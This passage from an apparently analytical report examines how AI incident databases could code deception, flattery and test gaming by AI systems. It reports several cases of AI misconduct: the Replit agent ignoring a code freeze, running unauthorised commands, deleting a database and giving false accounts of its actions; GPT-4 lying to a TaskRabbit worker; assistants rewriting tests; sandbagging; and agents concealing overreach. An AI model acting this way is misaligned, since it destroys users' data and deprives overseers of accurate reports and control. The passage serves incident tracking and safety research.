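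When a category is rare, even a good coder can also apply it wrongly more often than correctly. Suppose 10 of 1,000 incidents involve strategic deception. A good coder recognises nine of them and wrongly applies the code to only 2% of the other 990, which is about 20 incidents. The code then appears on about 29 entries, and fewer than a third of them are correct.

The agreement figures in *Scheming in the wild* don't remove this worry. Two reviewers scored 52 posts and agreed at 0.70 on the type of scale used in MIT's pilot. Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77. These are good results, but the team had chosen the posts to include examples of every behaviour it was looking for. In the full collection, only 895 of the 183,420 posts, about one in 200, scored five or more. If the model wrongly gave one post in 400 a score of five or more, its mistakes would account for about half of the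 895.

This matters more for counting cases of deception than for finding them. A researcher looking for cases could read all 29 entries in a day or two and discard the wrong ones, but publishing 29 as the total would overstate the number nearly threefold.

### Coding conduct and leaving motive blank

One compromise is to code what the system observably did. An entry could record that the system made a false statement about its own actions or results, altered a test, or agreed with a false claim by the user. The coder would leave the motive blank. In the billing case, the answers would be as follows:

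| Conduct | Wrong folder | Flattery | Rewritten tests | Lie to meet the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement about its actions or results | Yes | Yes | No, since the rewritten tests do pass | Yes |
| Altered a test | No | No | Yes | No |
| Agreed with the user's false claim | Only if the programmer made one | Yes | Only if the programmer made one | Only if the programmer made one |
| Had results that contradicted its report | No | Yes | Yes, from the original tests | Yes |

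The field for altered tests identifies gaming, which none of the applied schemes does. It would need a second field for software written to fit the test cases, and a note on whether the system disclosed the change. Without that note, an assistant that openly corrected an outdated test would get the same incident code as one that altered a test to cheat.

The table has a fourth row because the three kinds of conduct alone would not separate the lie from the wrong-folder mistake, since both produce a false statement. The row records whether the assistant had contradictory results, which someone can check if the logs were kept, without a theory of what the assistant wanted. The answer would still be "yes" for an assistant that received the full results and misread them. It would also be "yes" for both the flattery and the lie, so separating those two would still depend on motive.

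"Agreed with a false claim" is harder to apply to opinions than to facts. A coder can check a user's claim that his medication is poison, but would need some rule for when an opinion, such as that his business plan is brilliant, is bad enough to count as false. The coder also can't tell from one conversation whether the chatbot agreed because the user wanted it to.

### Marking motive as known or potential

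Coders could instead record motive using GMF's two confidence labels, "known" and "potential". They could label GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker "strategic deception: known" and cite the model's written plan as the supporting passage.

The marks work less well for a case like Replit's. The public evidence doesn't make it probable that the agent lied on purpose, so even "potential" would be too strong, and a careful coder would leave the label off.

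A third mark, "alleged", would fix this. It would mean that a source accuses the system of deception and that the coder takes no position. The AIID's definition of an incident already uses the word this way for harm. The mark would make press wording less harmful, because a coder who copied "lied" from a headline would be recording only an accusation. Researchers who wanted only well-supported cases could filter out those marked "alleged".

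Alleged deception would still be a poor measure of actual deception, because angry customers are more likely than satisfied ones to accuse software of lying, and people who believe a lie don't report it.

### Scoring several categories at once

The MIT AI Incident Tracker suggests that in future work, a model could score the relevance of every category in each taxonomy instead of choosing one, so that readers could see when more than one applied. Incident 1152 might then have a high score for 7.3, because of the deleted database, and lower scores for 7.1 (AI pursuing its own goals) and 3.1 (false or misleading information).

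This would be the easiest change, because it reuses existing categories and the tracker's team already plans to reclassify all of the AIID's reports with a better model. It would also stop the main harm from hiding everything else about an incident, as the data loss seems to have done here.

A relevance score is ambiguous. A score of 40 out of 100 for 7.1 could mean that there is a 40% chance the agent pursued its own goal, or that the agent certainly did so but this was a minor part of the event. The tracker's team also notes that language models tend to bunch their ratings in a narrow part of a scale. If most incidents scored between 30 and 50 for 7.1, a small change in the cut-off would greatly change the number of cases found.

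Adding more scores wouldn't add the missing categories either. The MIT taxonomy has no subdomain for flattery, so an incident about a sycophantic chatbot would get middling scores in several subdomains that don't describe it. Gaming and deception would still share one score under subdomain 7.1.

### Incident 1152 recoded

The conduct-based option would replace the Replit entry's single subdomain with several narrower findings:

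| Field | Code for incident 1152 | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Acted against an explicit instruction | Yes, more than once | Why the instruction failed to stop it |
| False statement about its actions or results | Yes, on the rollback; alleged, on the unit test | Whether the test ran and whether the agent had the result |
| Produced invented data | Yes, as reported | Whether it was meant as sample data or as a cover for bugs |
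| Altered a test | Not reported | Whether anyone checked the test files |
| Agreed with the user's false claim | Not established | Whether the admission of lying was true |
| Had results that contradicted its report | Not established | What the logs contain |
| Motive | Blank | Whether the agent was deceiving Lemkin, guessing or doing something else |

The evidence for the first row is fairly strong. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent admitted running unauthorised commands when questioned, and the missing records support the admission. According to The Register, Lemkin wrote on 20 July that the agent had violated the freeze again, seconds after he posted that Replit had no way to enforce one.

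In the second row, Lemkin said the agent told him that it had destroyed all versions of the database. This is the best documented of the agent's false statements about its own actions, because the rollback later worked, but the most likely explanation is ordinary error. A researcher who treated every "yes" in this field as a lie would therefore include this statement, even though it is the least likely to be one.

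With the recoding, a search for agents that invented data would return Replit's entry but not the PocketOS deletion, judging by the OECD's summary of the latter. A developer could also see that Replit's entry describes at least two problems, and that separating the development and production databases solves only one.

The entry would not settle whether the agent lied. The reports rely heavily on Lemkin's posts, so even the "yes" answers should cite a source. If Replit published the postmortem it promised, a coder could probably fill in whether the test had run and what the agent had received without changing the rest of the entry. Under the MIT taxonomy, the same evidence might change the subdomain or the intent code, but neither would show whether the test had run.

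The best of these options seems to be fields for conduct, with a separate mark for whether a motive is alleged, potential or known. Coders could then agree on what the agent did while disagreeing about why, and the database would record both the conduct and the motive.

### How other schemes handle the same behaviours

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* page listed 44 incidents when it described its sources and grading. It scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception, meaning what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Its four tiers are based on the oversight needed, which is easier to judge than motive, but scoring overreach still requires judging whether the agent knew it was exceeding its scope.

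Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. If METR had allowed only one code per incident, it would have lost information about more than half of them. In five incidents, the agent's steps could have fooled a user even on closer review.

There is less public evidence of checking for the grading than for the MIT codes. Claude Opus 4.7 places each incident within its tier, and METR's page includes no comparison with human graders. The page refers readers to an appendix of METR's *Frontier Risk Report* for the rubric, prompts and scores. Seven of the incidents come from Anthropic's published report on Opus 4.7, so the model has probably graded some of its own behaviour.

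METR also avoids the hardest part of the AIID's problem, which is separating out ordinary errors. It includes only incidents in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention, so most ordinary errors should be excluded before grading starts. It also had transcripts for the 18 incidents from its own evaluations, whereas AIID coders usually have to filter out errors using news reports.

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 incidents from the AIID and a similar repository, AIAAIC. Two of the researchers coded why each incident had happened, and they could apply as many "failure modes" as fitted. When a lawyer used invented citations in court, for example, they recorded both the system's false output and the lawyer's failure to check it.

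The coders applied 14 modes, none of them specific to flattery, deception or test gaming. "Hallucination", with 56 incidents, covers false, misleading or inaccurate claims presented as facts, so it would include both the wrong-folder report and the lie. The published list omits any mode in the codebook that the coders never used, so readers can't tell from the list alone whether a category for deception was missing or unused. The coders had few chances to apply one to coding assistants, since only three of the 499 incidents involved systems that produced code.

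When reports left the harm unclear, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong. This may be reasonable for harm, but if coders also assumed the worst about motive, they would record many ordinary errors as lies.

*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) presents 32 labels for responses to AI failures, although it describes the scheme as a taxonomy of systemic AI failures. Popchanovska and colleagues extracted these responses from 6,893 news articles and sorted them under headings such as access management, model alignment, and restrictions on a system or feature. Replit's separation of its databases would get a label, but the invented test results would get one only if somebody had responded to them. The scheme could show which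 remedies people chose for deceptive systems if another taxonomy first identified those systems.

| Scheme | Flattery | Strategic deception | Test gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | No | Yes, on its own scale | Included, but without a scale of its own |
| Li and colleagues | No | No, grouped with other false output | No |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | No | Defined, but not counted separately in the total | Only deliberate underperformance |

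The last entry refers to "sandbagging", in which a model hides what it can do, for example by doing badly on a test whose result might restrict its use. If an assistant rewrites tests to get a better result, that would have to count as misaligned behaviour in general. None of the four schemes has a category for flattery, perhaps because a flattering chatbot breaks no instruction and leaves its user satisfied.

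### Whether the AIID would accept such a scheme

A conduct-based scheme could probably meet most of the criteria in the AI Incident Database's taxonomy policy of 30 May 2025, which groups them under seven headings. It would address failures in the database's own entries without substantially duplicating an existing taxonomy. Its fields could have unique identifiers, a machine-readable format and the required licence. The criteria also include established expertise and a documented method, with a strong preference for peer review, so a sponsor would need to test the definitions on real entries and publish how often coders agreed.

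Categories should describe incidents objectively, "without blaming implicated parties", which favours recording conduct over motive. "Altered a test" describes an act, while "strategic deception" is closer to an accusation, and a developer could fairly object to seeing it on an entry based on one customer's posts. Marking the label as "alleged" would help, provided the site always displayed the two together.

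Maintenance would be the hardest criterion to meet. The policy gives preference to organisations that will keep applying their taxonomy to new incidents, and to taxonomies that already cover the applicable incidents. CSET has stopped annotating and GMF's visible counts have stalled, so a new scheme that relied on volunteers would probably stall too. A language model could do a first pass, with people checking every entry it flagged for altered tests or false statements and a sample of the rest.

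Nobody appears to have added a scheme of this kind. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database listed only CSETv1, GMF and the MIT taxonomy as applied, and no post title on its blog up to 11 August mentions another. The policy refers to "applicable" incidents, so a sponsor wouldn't have to start with the whole database. Entries on chatbots and agents would be enough, since other systems, such as face-recognition cameras, make no claims about their own work.
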